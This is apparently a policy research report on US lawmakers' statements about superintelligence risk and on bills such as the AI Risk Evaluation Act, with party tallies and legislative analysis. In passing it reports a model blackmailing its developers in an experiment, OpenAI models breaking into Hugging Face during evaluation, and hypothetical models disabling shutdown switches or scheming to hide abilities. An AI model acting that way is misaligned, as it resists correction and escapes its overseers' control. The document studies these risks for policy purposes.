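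Cruz changed his position the most, though the word "catastrophic" makes the change sound larger than it was. The threats he named mainly concern misuse, and he didn't mention loss of control in his post.

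## How the statements were spread across parties and factions

Crawford and Slotkin expected AI to surpass its designers, but both wanted the United States to build such AI first. The count below includes only members who thought AI that powerful would be dangerous even if it was American. Seven members qualify for 2025, or six if Sherman's undated web page is from 2026.

| Member | Party and chamber | Date | Setting | Form |
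|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | Republican, House | 4 June | News interview | Attributed |
| Murphy | Democrat, Senate | 16 June | Substack essay | Direct on jobs, attributed on control |
| Beyer | Democrat, House | About July | Business forum | Direct |
| Sanders | Independent, Senate | July | Online interview | Attributed |
| Hawley | Republican, Senate | 4 September | Conference speech | Direct |
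| Sanders | Independent, Senate | 24 October | News interview | Unclear, because the reporter paraphrased it |
| Sanders | Independent, Senate | 2 December | Newspaper article | Attributed, with a last line close to direct |
| Foster | Democrat, House | 6 December | Podcast | Direct, going by the show's summary |
| Sanders | Independent, Senate | 8 December | Senate speech | Attributed |
| Sanders | Independent, Senate | 28 December | Television interview | Attributed, with a mild conclusion of his own |
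| Murphy | Democrat, Senate | 2025, month unknown | Speech in Paris | Direct |
| Sherman | Democrat, House | Autumn 2025 or later | His website | Direct |

This section leaves out two well-known remarks because Greene was speaking figuratively about land when she mentioned a "future Skynet," and Murphy didn't explain in his November post how AI would destroy "us."

Sanders made five of the twelve statements, so counting statements would mostly measure how often one senator spoke. Counting members is fairer.

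| Faction | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Progressives | Sanders | 1 |
| Other Democrats | Murphy, Foster, Beyer and probably Sherman | 4 |
| Populist Republicans | Hawley, Greene | 2 |
| Other Republicans | None | 0 |

The faction labels are rough, since factions have no official boundaries. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) named five progressives shaping a confrontational Democratic line on AI: Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Representative Ro Khanna of California, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine. Murphy's attacks on corporate greed would fit well enough with this group, and counting him as a progressive would change the Democratic split to two progressives and three others.

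### Greene's remark about extinction

Greene's posts on X alone would barely have qualified her for the count. She was clearer in an interview on 4 June, while she was fighting the moratorium on state AI laws. Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, quoted her as saying that even AI's creators admit they "don't know if AI will kill us all".

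Her statement is modest, because she was reporting other people's ignorance rather than a forecast, but it is the only entry in the table that quotes a member mentioning everyone dying. Foster's podcast was about extinction, but the comparison with nuclear risk comes from the show's notes.

Greene seems to have used the point to support a different argument. In a short House speech the same day, printed in the Congressional Record, she complained that the bill would let AI "run rampant" and protect an industry whose future nobody knew. She spent most of the speech on federalism and much of the rest on avoiding a war with China, and she didn't mention AI killing anyone. A member who feared extinction would probably have raised it with the colleagues whose votes she wanted, though she may have judged that states' rights would persuade more of them.

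### A survey by language model

On 16 January 2026 a user of LessWrong, an internet forum where many people worry about AI, posted *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of every sitting member's public statements on AI. The survey used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for the statements. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a danger to humanity and not only to the United States, and how far rivalry with China drove their views. It plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

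Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the plots leave them out. The author judged that roughly 20 of the others took AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties. The plot for danger to humanity looked "mostly like noise", except that most of the highest scorers were Democrats.

The post lists 21 members by name, each with a short label. Ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans and the last is Sanders. The parties are less evenly split among the members whose labels also describe them as worried about safety.

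| Label | Democrats | Republicans | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about safety | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| "Mostly", "somewhat" or "maybe" worried | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not clearly worried, or only about China | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The two Republicans in the top row are Hawley and Moran, and Moran is also labeled as still very focused on China. In the author's reading, ten members of each party took AGI seriously, and nine of those Democrats were also worried about it to some degree, compared with four of the Republicans.

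Of the ten people in the top row, only Sanders, Foster, Hawley and probably Sherman made a qualifying statement in 2025. Blumenthal's, Krishnamoorthi's and Tokuda's quotes come from hearings, and Lieu's and Wasserman Schultz's have no traceable date. Moran asked for more research on overseeing AI without saying what he feared. Foster qualifies, but the post quotes older material from him. His line about having tracked AI's "exponential growth" since the 1990s comes, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, from a statement on a House task force's report, which was published at the end of 2024.

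The post was meant to show where members stood, not what they had said in one calendar year, so its use of older quotes isn't a mistake. An old quote is decent evidence of a member's position unless the member has since changed their mind, as some do. Anyone relying on what Beyer said in 2023, for example, would have put him among the sceptics.

Some of the post's labels are generous. It quotes Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, as saying that winning in AI matters as much as the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called AI one of the most consequential technological changes of the century. Both remarks are about AI's importance, and neither mentions machines that match human beings. The only evidence the post gives for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone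 Dies*. Without these three, there would be seven Republicans and ten Democrats.

Greene is not on the list. She resigned from Congress on 5 January, eleven days before the post appeared, so a survey of current members could properly leave her out. But she is one of only two Republicans who qualify for 2025.

The scores are also noisy, as the author admits. One commenter pointed out that language models have a poor record of rating things on a numerical scale. The author tried to reduce the problem by averaging the numbers GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability. If the model was 70% likely to answer 90 and 30% likely to answer 30, the member scored 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. Averaging removes some of the randomness of a single answer, but it can't help if the model consistently scores fluent talk about AI as concern about it.

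The author also suspected that members at both ends of the political spectrum worried more than moderates, which would make the plot look like a U "if you squint at it". A commenter replied that the shape could arise simply because Congress has few moderates. For example, if 5% of members were worried wherever they stood, and there were 180 on the left, 20 in the middle and 180 on the right, the plot would still show a U, with nine worried members on the left, one in the middle and nine on the right. The author accepted that this was possible but still thought the U was probably real.

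The 2025 statements fit the U-shaped pattern only on the Republican side. Both Republicans are populists, but four of the other five members are fairly mainstream Democrats.

### Attitudes to AI in general

A survey from June 2026 found a much sharper division between the parties. Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, a Washington news publication, classified 256 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed. (The figures for each party add up to only 255.) Mathur based the labels on public statements and bills, then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

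The first version of Mathur's database listed a dozen more Democrats as critical. After Mathur's emails went out, anxious press officers said their members' views were more nuanced. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had said he feared "a revolution on our hands", but the statement he sent began with AI's "tremendous innovation", and Mathur moved him to the mixed group. Returning the dozen to the critical group would raise its share of the 134 Democrats in the database to nearly 70%, about the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive.

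These figures are weak evidence of members' views on superintelligence. Mathur usually classed a member as critical for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws, or for a remark like one by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, about the government and Americans' privacy. A member can take either position without believing that AI will ever match a person. A member can also both like and fear AI, as Beyer does.

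Nearly 60% of 134 is about 80 critical Democrats, while at most four Democrats made a qualifying statement in 2025. Even if all four were among the 80, about 19 out of every 20 critics had made no such statement.

### Divisions among Democrats

Few of the Democrats who are most hostile to AI have warned about superintelligence. Of the five progressives on the Axios list, only Sanders made a qualifying statement in 2025. At a hearing in 2026, Ocasio-Cortez held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data centre. Warren proposed taxing AI companies, and Khanna wanted to hire a million Americans for public works and technical training. They were responding to pollution, inequality and lost jobs. Foster and Beyer have said more about losing control of AI than any of the progressives except Sanders, but neither leads a faction.

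The progressives were also divided. Khanna called data centres largely "extractive" but did not support Sanders's moratorium on building them. When Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Common Dreams, which is sympathetic to them, described their campaign for stricter federal rules as "a relatively lonely fight".

Democrats also disagreed about how much to give up for a federal law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on a safety bill with Obernolte, and their first draft could have limited what states do about AI. Some in her party criticized her for it, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. In an interview reproduced by his office, Lieu praised the pair for introducing the bill but complained that House Republican leaders had not passed any law with guardrails on AI that term.

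Lieu almost certainly takes extinction seriously. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and told Roll Call in 2024 that he was still concerned. If AI might kill everyone, a national safety rule could be worth some loss of state power. A member who worries mainly about chatbots or jobs might find that tradeoff less worthwhile, since states have been writing their own laws on those subjects. This is only a guess at why Democrats differed over the draft, and Lieu may simply have been glad that somebody had written one.

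His absence from the table also shows the main weakness of counting only one year's statements. The count misses members who had made up their minds earlier and saw no need to repeat themselves.

### Was the concern bipartisan?

Hawley and Greene are very far from Sanders politically, but all three were suspicious of the same small group of companies and wanted to slow or restrain them. Greene's interview is the earliest precisely dated statement in the table. Axios wrote in 2026 that Sanders's position on superintelligence didn't fit the traditional left-right spectrum. It saw the same realignment in the politics of data centres, citing Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

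Hawley and Greene were also contradicting a president of their own party, so their statements may indicate more private worry among Republicans than statements from two Democrats would indicate among Democrats.

Leaving out hearings also hides some Republican concern. At the June 2025 hearing, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed its developers, Transformer reported, and Dusty Johnson spoke of how scared his colleagues must be. But including that hearing would add at least as much Democratic concern. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda voiced concern there, and Seth Moulton of Massachusetts proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

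Only two of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, Greene and Hawley, qualified. Their concerns were mostly about disputes they were already engaged in. Greene opposed a clause that took power from the states, and Hawley had been attacking technology companies for years. Hawley mentioned superintelligence in one sentence of a long speech, and Greene mentioned extinction in one sentence of an interview.

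Few members on the Democratic side voiced concern either. Counting the independents who sit with the party, five of about 260 did, or roughly one in 50. With numbers this small, the difference between the parties could be due to chance. If a member who voiced concern were equally likely to come from either side, five or more of the seven would come from the Democratic side about 23% of the time (29 in 128).

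Chance is a less plausible explanation for both Republicans being populists. If populists made up a fifth of the party in Congress, which is a guess, two Republicans picked at random would both be populists only one time in 25. But this result depends on who is counted. A broader count could include Westerman, who is not a populist, because he expressed regret that anyone had discovered AI. The split would then be five to three, and the Republicans would no longer all be populists.

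Members who sound alarmed about AI may not fear the same thing. At a roundtable in April 2026, people from both parties shared their worries about AI, according to an article republished by the Office of Representative Min. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornography made with someone's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up energy use and the administration's use of AI in its war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was concerned that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. McGuire feared AI that disobeys, but he wanted a more obedient weapon, which is not what Hinton was worried about. Members of both parties could share a general concern about AI and still fail to agree on any clause of a bill.

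The concern was bipartisan in 2025 in the sense that members of both parties voiced it, but it was not common in either party, and among Republicans it had not spread beyond a couple of populists.

Concern spread further in 2026. On 10 September, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the alarm had "gone bipartisan". The column cited Murphy, who now accused AI companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first", then Lieu, Sanders, Beyer and "even" Cruz. The word "even" suggests that worried Republicans were still unusual. Rozen likewise reported that Democrats had led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans.

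Cruz's addition to the group matters because he chairs a powerful committee and is not from Hawley's wing of the party, although the dangers he named were biological and nuclear. After Greene left Congress, Hawley was the only Republican in the 2025 table still serving. NOTUS described "AI populism" as central to Hawley's politics by then, citing his plans to keep children off chatbots and make AI companies comply with safety measures.

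## Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act

In a speech on 4 September 2025, Hawley called for government inspection of frontier AI systems. On 29 September, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require it, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would make developers of the largest AI systems give the Department of Energy access to them, and would forbid developers to release a system until they had cooperated. It would not ban superintelligence or require a licence to build it. The bill covers runaway AI in some detail, but the sponsors' statements on the day they introduced it were about other issues.

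### What the bill would require

As introduced, the bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion small calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure for its reporting rules.

Developers of such systems would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requests to run it. That could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the system behaves). Nobody could deploy a system without doing both. Deploying means giving anyone outside the company access, whether by selling the system or by publishing it for free download.

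The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. It applies to developers that refuse a request and to those that release a system without complying.

The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. Its testers would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and they would try to jailbreak each system (trick it into ignoring its safety rules). Much of the testing would be classified. Where feasible, the programme would also bring in outside assessors and run "blind model evaluations", though the bill does not specify whether the testers, the company or the model would be blind. Each company would get a formal report on the risks the tests found.

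Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing; propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously; and suggest whether the work needs a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

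The bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. The department would have to pay for testers and computers from its existing budget.

### A developer just over the line

Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, for a total of 10¹⁹ a second. The model passes the threshold on the 116th day of training, and training ends on the 128th, after 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

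The company has to join the programme before releasing the model. It may have to join at the start of training, because the bill defines developers to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The company has to hand over the code, data and weights if the department requests them. The department then tests the model and writes its report.

The bill sets no pass mark and gives the Secretary no power to block a release. If a company has done everything the department asked, it can release its model the day after the report, even if the report finds that the model disabled its own shutdown switch in one test out of fifty.

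The bill requires a developer to cooperate but does not require its model to be safe, a distinction that press coverage tended to miss. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* referred to "testing and approval".

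In practice the difference could be small, because the bill sets no deadline for the department either. Officials who disliked a model could keep requesting material, and the company would break the law if it released the model with a request unanswered. A 90-day violation would cost it at least $90 million. A company that expected to earn more than $1 million a day from the model might accept that if it were confident of getting the minimum fine.

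The bill has other drafting problems. The ban has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before the programme existed. "Developer" also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold. A start-up that adapted a very large open model would therefore have to take part, but it could not supply the original training data because it never had it. A rival that stopped training at exactly 10²⁶ operations, less than 12 days sooner than the company in the example, would have no obligations to the department.

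### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

The programme's first task is to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists five kinds:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- scheming
- a risk that an adversary will use AI as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"

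An attempt at any of them counts as well.

The bill lists seven behaviours that count as loss of control, and only the last, behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity", requires any harm. No penalty depends on this definition, so its breadth would not expose developers to fines, but it could spoil the data. If a model ignored a formatting instruction 2,000 times in 100,000 test conversations and tried to switch off its monitoring once, a literal reading of the bill would give 2,001 loss-of-control scenarios, or about 2%. The figure would still be about 2% if the model tried to switch off its monitoring ten times.

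The bill defines scheming more clearly, as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", for instance by hiding its abilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight. Foster worried about this behaviour, which is also the hardest to test for because a system that hides its abilities well will hide them during the test. Jailbreaking might expose some hidden abilities. The bill includes no other way to detect them, though it may be unfair to expect one when researchers don't have one either.

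The bill defines superintelligence as a system that has human-level ability, independence and the potential to modify itself, or that could easily be modified to have all three. A system more intelligent than any human would not qualify if it could not modify itself and could not easily be changed to do so. The clause on self-modification includes the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which makes superintelligence dangerous by definition.

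Those words are the closest the bill comes to a direct statement of concern. The better-known clause about "existential threats to humanity" only requires the programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or pose such threats, and a senator could support that inquiry without believing in the danger. The plan for permanent oversight must address the same possibilities.

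The programme must also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This provision would not let the Energy Department seize a company, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass another law to carry out the drastic options.

### What the sponsors announced

The press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), opens by describing a programme to track concerns about "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". Hawley repeated that phrase in his statement, saying Congress must not let the three "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal listed infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither man mentioned superintelligence, loss of control or a threat to humanity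 in his statement.

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quoted a memo about the bill the same day, which listed "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as examples of what the programme would study.

| Incident the programme would study | Hawley's statement | Blumenthal's statement | Memo, as Axios quoted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes |
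| Scheming | No | No | No |
| Use as a weapon by an adversary | Implied by "national security" | No | Yes |
| Threat to infrastructure | Implied by "national security" | Yes | No |
| Erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Yes, except competition | Yes, except competition | No |

In their own statements, the sponsors covered the three kinds of incident in which AI harms security or society, but not the two in which it disobeys or deceives the people in charge of it. The harms they stressed take up one line of the definition, which is flawed because it joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and". A strict reader could conclude that AI must erode all three at once, so a system that only put people out of work might not qualify.

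The gap probably exists because Hawley was more worried about jobs than about runaway AI, as his other remarks suggest, and accepted the rest of the text as part of a serious testing programme. He may also have thought voters would find the threat to jobs easier to understand. Either way, the bill is weaker evidence of his fears than it appears to be. Staff and lawyers draft senators' bills, and this one had two sponsors, so it is hard to know which of them wanted the clauses on superintelligence.

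The record of what Blumenthal said outside hearings in 2025 is thin. The clearest example is his statement in the release, which focuses on consumer protection. He said that AI companies "have rushed to market with products that are unsafe" and often lacked basic testing, and that the programme would help the public gain from AI "while avoiding many of its pitfalls". His stronger warnings come from hearings, such as "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it" in the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, which dates from July 2023. He may have said more in 2025 in interviews that got less attention. On the available evidence, he does not belong among the members who voiced concern about superintelligence or human extinction that year, although he cosponsored the bill that dealt with the subject most explicitly.

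### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the bill raised risks that the sponsors' statements had not mentioned. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, described the bill as a way to test for "weaponization and loss-of-control risks". The nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, told FedScoop that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could "supersede human intelligence", Congress needed to get serious about oversight.

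The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the bill its warmest review. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, called the bill "an exciting step". The author liked the disclosure of nearly everything before release, the focus on catastrophic risks and the deadline for a permanent plan. The author also took the nationalization clause as a sign that the drafters were serious about superintelligence.

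One of the author's two main reservations was that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so the permanent plan should also cover how the United States could be sure that other countries were preventing or managing it. The bill does cover some foreign companies, since its ban applies to any "person" who deploys a system in American commerce. A Chinese company would have to open its model to the Energy Department on request if it wanted American customers, but not if it stayed out of the American market.

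The other reservation was that the bill requires no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. This is broadly right, since no developer would have to volunteer anything at that stage. But it is slightly too harsh, because the reference to starting a training run gives the Secretary some basis for requesting information early, and a company that refused would be fined. A company could still argue that its model was not covered until the 116th day, because the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could also argue that a model used only by its own staff was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

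Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to the whole idea, arguing that the bill would make companies spend time and resources "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of maintaining America's lead. It quoted Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball has since joined OpenAI. Reason also thought Hawley's fear of imminent job losses was overblown, though this criticism applies more to his press release than to the testing programme.

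Ball's description is wrong about what the bill permits but could prove right about its effect. Chemical Facility Security News, which is not hostile to regulation in the way Reason is, similarly concluded that the bill gives the department no power to regulate, but that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty is "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. People who want the bill to work also have reason to worry about delay. With no new money and no deadline, the department might be slow to test models even if it did not want to block them, and companies would blame the law. Much of this objection would be met by a time limit after which a company could release its model if it had answered every request.

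The bill would also put the weights and code of every leading American model in the Energy Department without specifying how to protect them. The department guards nuclear weapons secrets, so it is a better choice than most, but a spy could steal everything by breaking into one place instead of several companies.

Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI makes a different criticism, that testing before release "is not enough" unless developers also report what goes wrong afterwards. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* applied the point to this bill, which has no permanent system for reporting incidents. The omission is odd because the bill carefully defines an "adverse AI incident". The department would estimate how likely such incidents were, but the bill would not require anyone to report them to the department.

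### Does a computing threshold catch the right systems?

Computing power is easy to measure and hard to fake, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model. It also gives some indication of ability, because developers have generally needed more computing power to build more capable models. A high threshold makes sense for a law aimed at superintelligence, since the first superintelligent system will probably be among the largest of its day and the law can exempt developers of small models.

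The threshold becomes less accurate with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, then after the programme's seven years a developer could use about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold, to match a model that had once required 10²⁶. The Act would still cover the most advanced systems, but it would miss new models as dangerous as the ones that had alarmed Congress at the start, which many more companies could by then afford to build.

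The drafters evidently anticipated this, since the permanent plan must take account of "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The Secretary may also propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This stops the department from extending its own powers, but it also makes correcting an outdated number in the definition about as hard as passing the bill.

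Distillation creates another gap, because it can transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one whose own training falls well below the threshold. The threshold also excludes computing power used after training, when a system may spend hours on a problem or run as thousands of copies at once.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a poor fit for the harms in the press release. A modest customer-service program could replace a call centre's staff, and a police force could misuse a face-recognition system, with far fewer operations than that. The threshold is much better suited to the fears that the sponsors barely mentioned.

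Events in 2026 exposed a problem with timing that no compute threshold would solve. OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The Office of Senator Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) notes that several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible. A leading company's newest models are very likely to exceed 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would probably have covered these, but the ban would not have applied because OpenAI had not deployed them. At most, the department could have asked for the models earlier and perhaps seen the danger in its own tests, if the models did not break out of its testing environment. MIRI's complaint about internal use turned out to be the most important criticism of the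 bill, though it may have seemed minor in November 2025.

### One new cosponsor and no vote

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, was proposing looser federal rules for AI developers that same month. Blumenthal was the only cosponsor for almost six months. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined him on 19 March 2026, according to the Congressional Record. She also cosponsored two of Hawley's other AI bills that day, so she may have been backing his general approach more than this programme.

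Blackburn sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered there, unless industry opposition stopped it. But in June the last recorded action in the U.S. Senate was still the bill's referral on 29 September 2025. There had been no floor debate, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members cosponsoring the bill.

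In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quoted the letter, in which they cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". They said such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage these agents could do to computer networks, and that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". They had introduced the bill a year earlier as protection for workers and civil liberties, but they were now arguing for it by citing risks that its definitions had included from the start. If they had the Hugging Face breach in mind, the bill's ban on deployment would not have covered it.

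House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, and he warned against smothering American innovation. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by 29 September, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. If S. 2938 has not passed by January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

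## Other bills by the members who spoke

Of the seven members in the 2025 count, only Hawley and Sanders seem to have introduced bills that would require AI companies to address superintelligence or loss of control. Hawley introduced the evaluation bill with Blumenthal, and Sanders introduced two bills in 2026. Sherman announced a bill to fund research. Murphy, Beyer, Foster and Greene have no known bill on the subject, although Beyer said in 2025 that AI needed kill switches. Lieu, Moran and Krishnamoorthi, who narrowly missed the count, also announced bills.

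### Which bills count

The table below lists bills with at least one main provision on AI that surpasses people or escapes their control. It leaves out bills on chatbots, copyright and jobs, because their merits don't depend on whether AI keeps improving. Making a company pay authors for training data, for example, doesn't change how capable its model is. Including such bills would also add a large part of Congress to the table, since members have introduced well over 150 AI bills, according to MeriTalk.

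The rule excludes most of the bills these members sponsored. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes Hawley's bills with Blumenthal on age checks for chatbots and with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on reporting layoffs caused by AI. Foster proposed having federal officials label AI-generated content, Beyer proposed having developers publish information about their training data, and Lieu proposed longer sentences for fraud committed with AI. All of these bills were still at the first stage of the legislative process in June 2026.

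A bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let people sue AI developers for harm. It was the hardest bill to leave out, because the threat of lawsuits might make developers more careful in general. But it covers harm to consumers and businesses, and no one could sue after human extinction.

| Member | Bill | Date | Cosponsors by party | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | AI Risk Evaluation Act | 29 September 2025 | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Sent to Senate committee |
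| Sanders | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | March 2026 | None known; a Democrat was to lead a House version | Introduced |
| Sanders | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | None known; a Democrat leads in the House | Introduced |
| Sherman | AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | Unknown | None known | Announced |
| Murphy, Beyer, Foster, Greene | None known | – | – | – |
| *Outside the 2025 count* | | | | |
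| Krishnamoorthi | AGI Safety Act | 25 June 2025 | None known | Announced |
| Moran | Incident-reporting bill | June 2026 | None known | Introduced |
| Lieu | AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | 1 Republican (Moran) | Introduced |

The cosponsors listed for the 2026 bills are those named at the launch, and others may have joined since. House members can't cosponsor a Senate bill, so Ocasio-Cortez and Casar are listed as leaders of House versions.

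### Two announcements that may have gone no further

Krishnamoorthi mentioned his bill, the AGI Safety Act, at the June 2025 hearing on competition with China. *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!*, a campaigner's post, quotes him as saying that it would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He appears never to have introduced the bill, and no bill number or text has surfaced.

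Such a bill would have been hard to write. Researchers have no test to confirm that an AI system shares human values, so a law could at most require a developer to produce evidence that it does. Laws for humans also work largely by threatening punishment, but a court can't jail a machine, and fining the developer helps only while the developer can still control the system.

Krishnamoorthi cosponsored the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency write a "playbook" for protecting American AI from foreign threats, according to WRNJ Radio. The bill isn't in the table because it is about spies and hackers. As a side benefit, preventing theft might make a model less likely to escape control, since thieves could be careless with it.

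Sherman's bill has a text, or at least a detailed plan. It would authorize research grants and set up a programme at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to look for ways to detect and prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and other signs that a system was setting its own goals. Sherman's office says he drew up the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

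His page is undated and gives no bill number, so it is unclear whether or when he introduced the bill. Passing it would authorize the grants but not fund them, because Congress provides the money in separate spending bills.

### The data centre moratorium

In December 2025, Sanders called for a halt to new data centres, and on 25 March 2026 he announced a bill to impose one. Ocasio-Cortez was expected to introduce a companion bill in the House, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

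The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. A 20-megawatt site could power at most 1,000 such racks, even without cooling, and would be small compared with the sites where the leading companies train their models.

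The halt would last until Congress passed laws that did all of the following:

- The government reviews AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the local community approves.

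Only the first condition concerns loss of control. The moratorium would continue if Congress passed a safety law, however strict, that left out the union jobs. Once Congress met every condition, building would resume, and a company whose product passed the review could keep working towards superintelligence.

The bill's list of warnings also leans toward jobs, which are the subject of six entries. It cites ten people but quotes only Hinton on extinction, with his "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out". Even so, by mentioning human extinction, Sanders's bill goes further than any of his main statements of 2025.

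The moratorium would slow AI gradually. Existing data centres would keep running, and a company could move its chips from serving customers to training new models. Growth would still become much harder, especially because the bill would ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. No country is likely to have a matching set of laws, so in practice the ban would cover almost every country, including allies. The export ban partly addresses the complaint that a halt at home would move AI development abroad, though China also makes its own chips.

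Reason (2026) objected that Sanders assumed only the owners of technology companies would gain from data centres. It argued that these companies make money by selling people products worth more to them than the price. This is a fair point about the second condition, but it doesn't address the first, because customers can be happy with a product that later turns out to be dangerous to everybody.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

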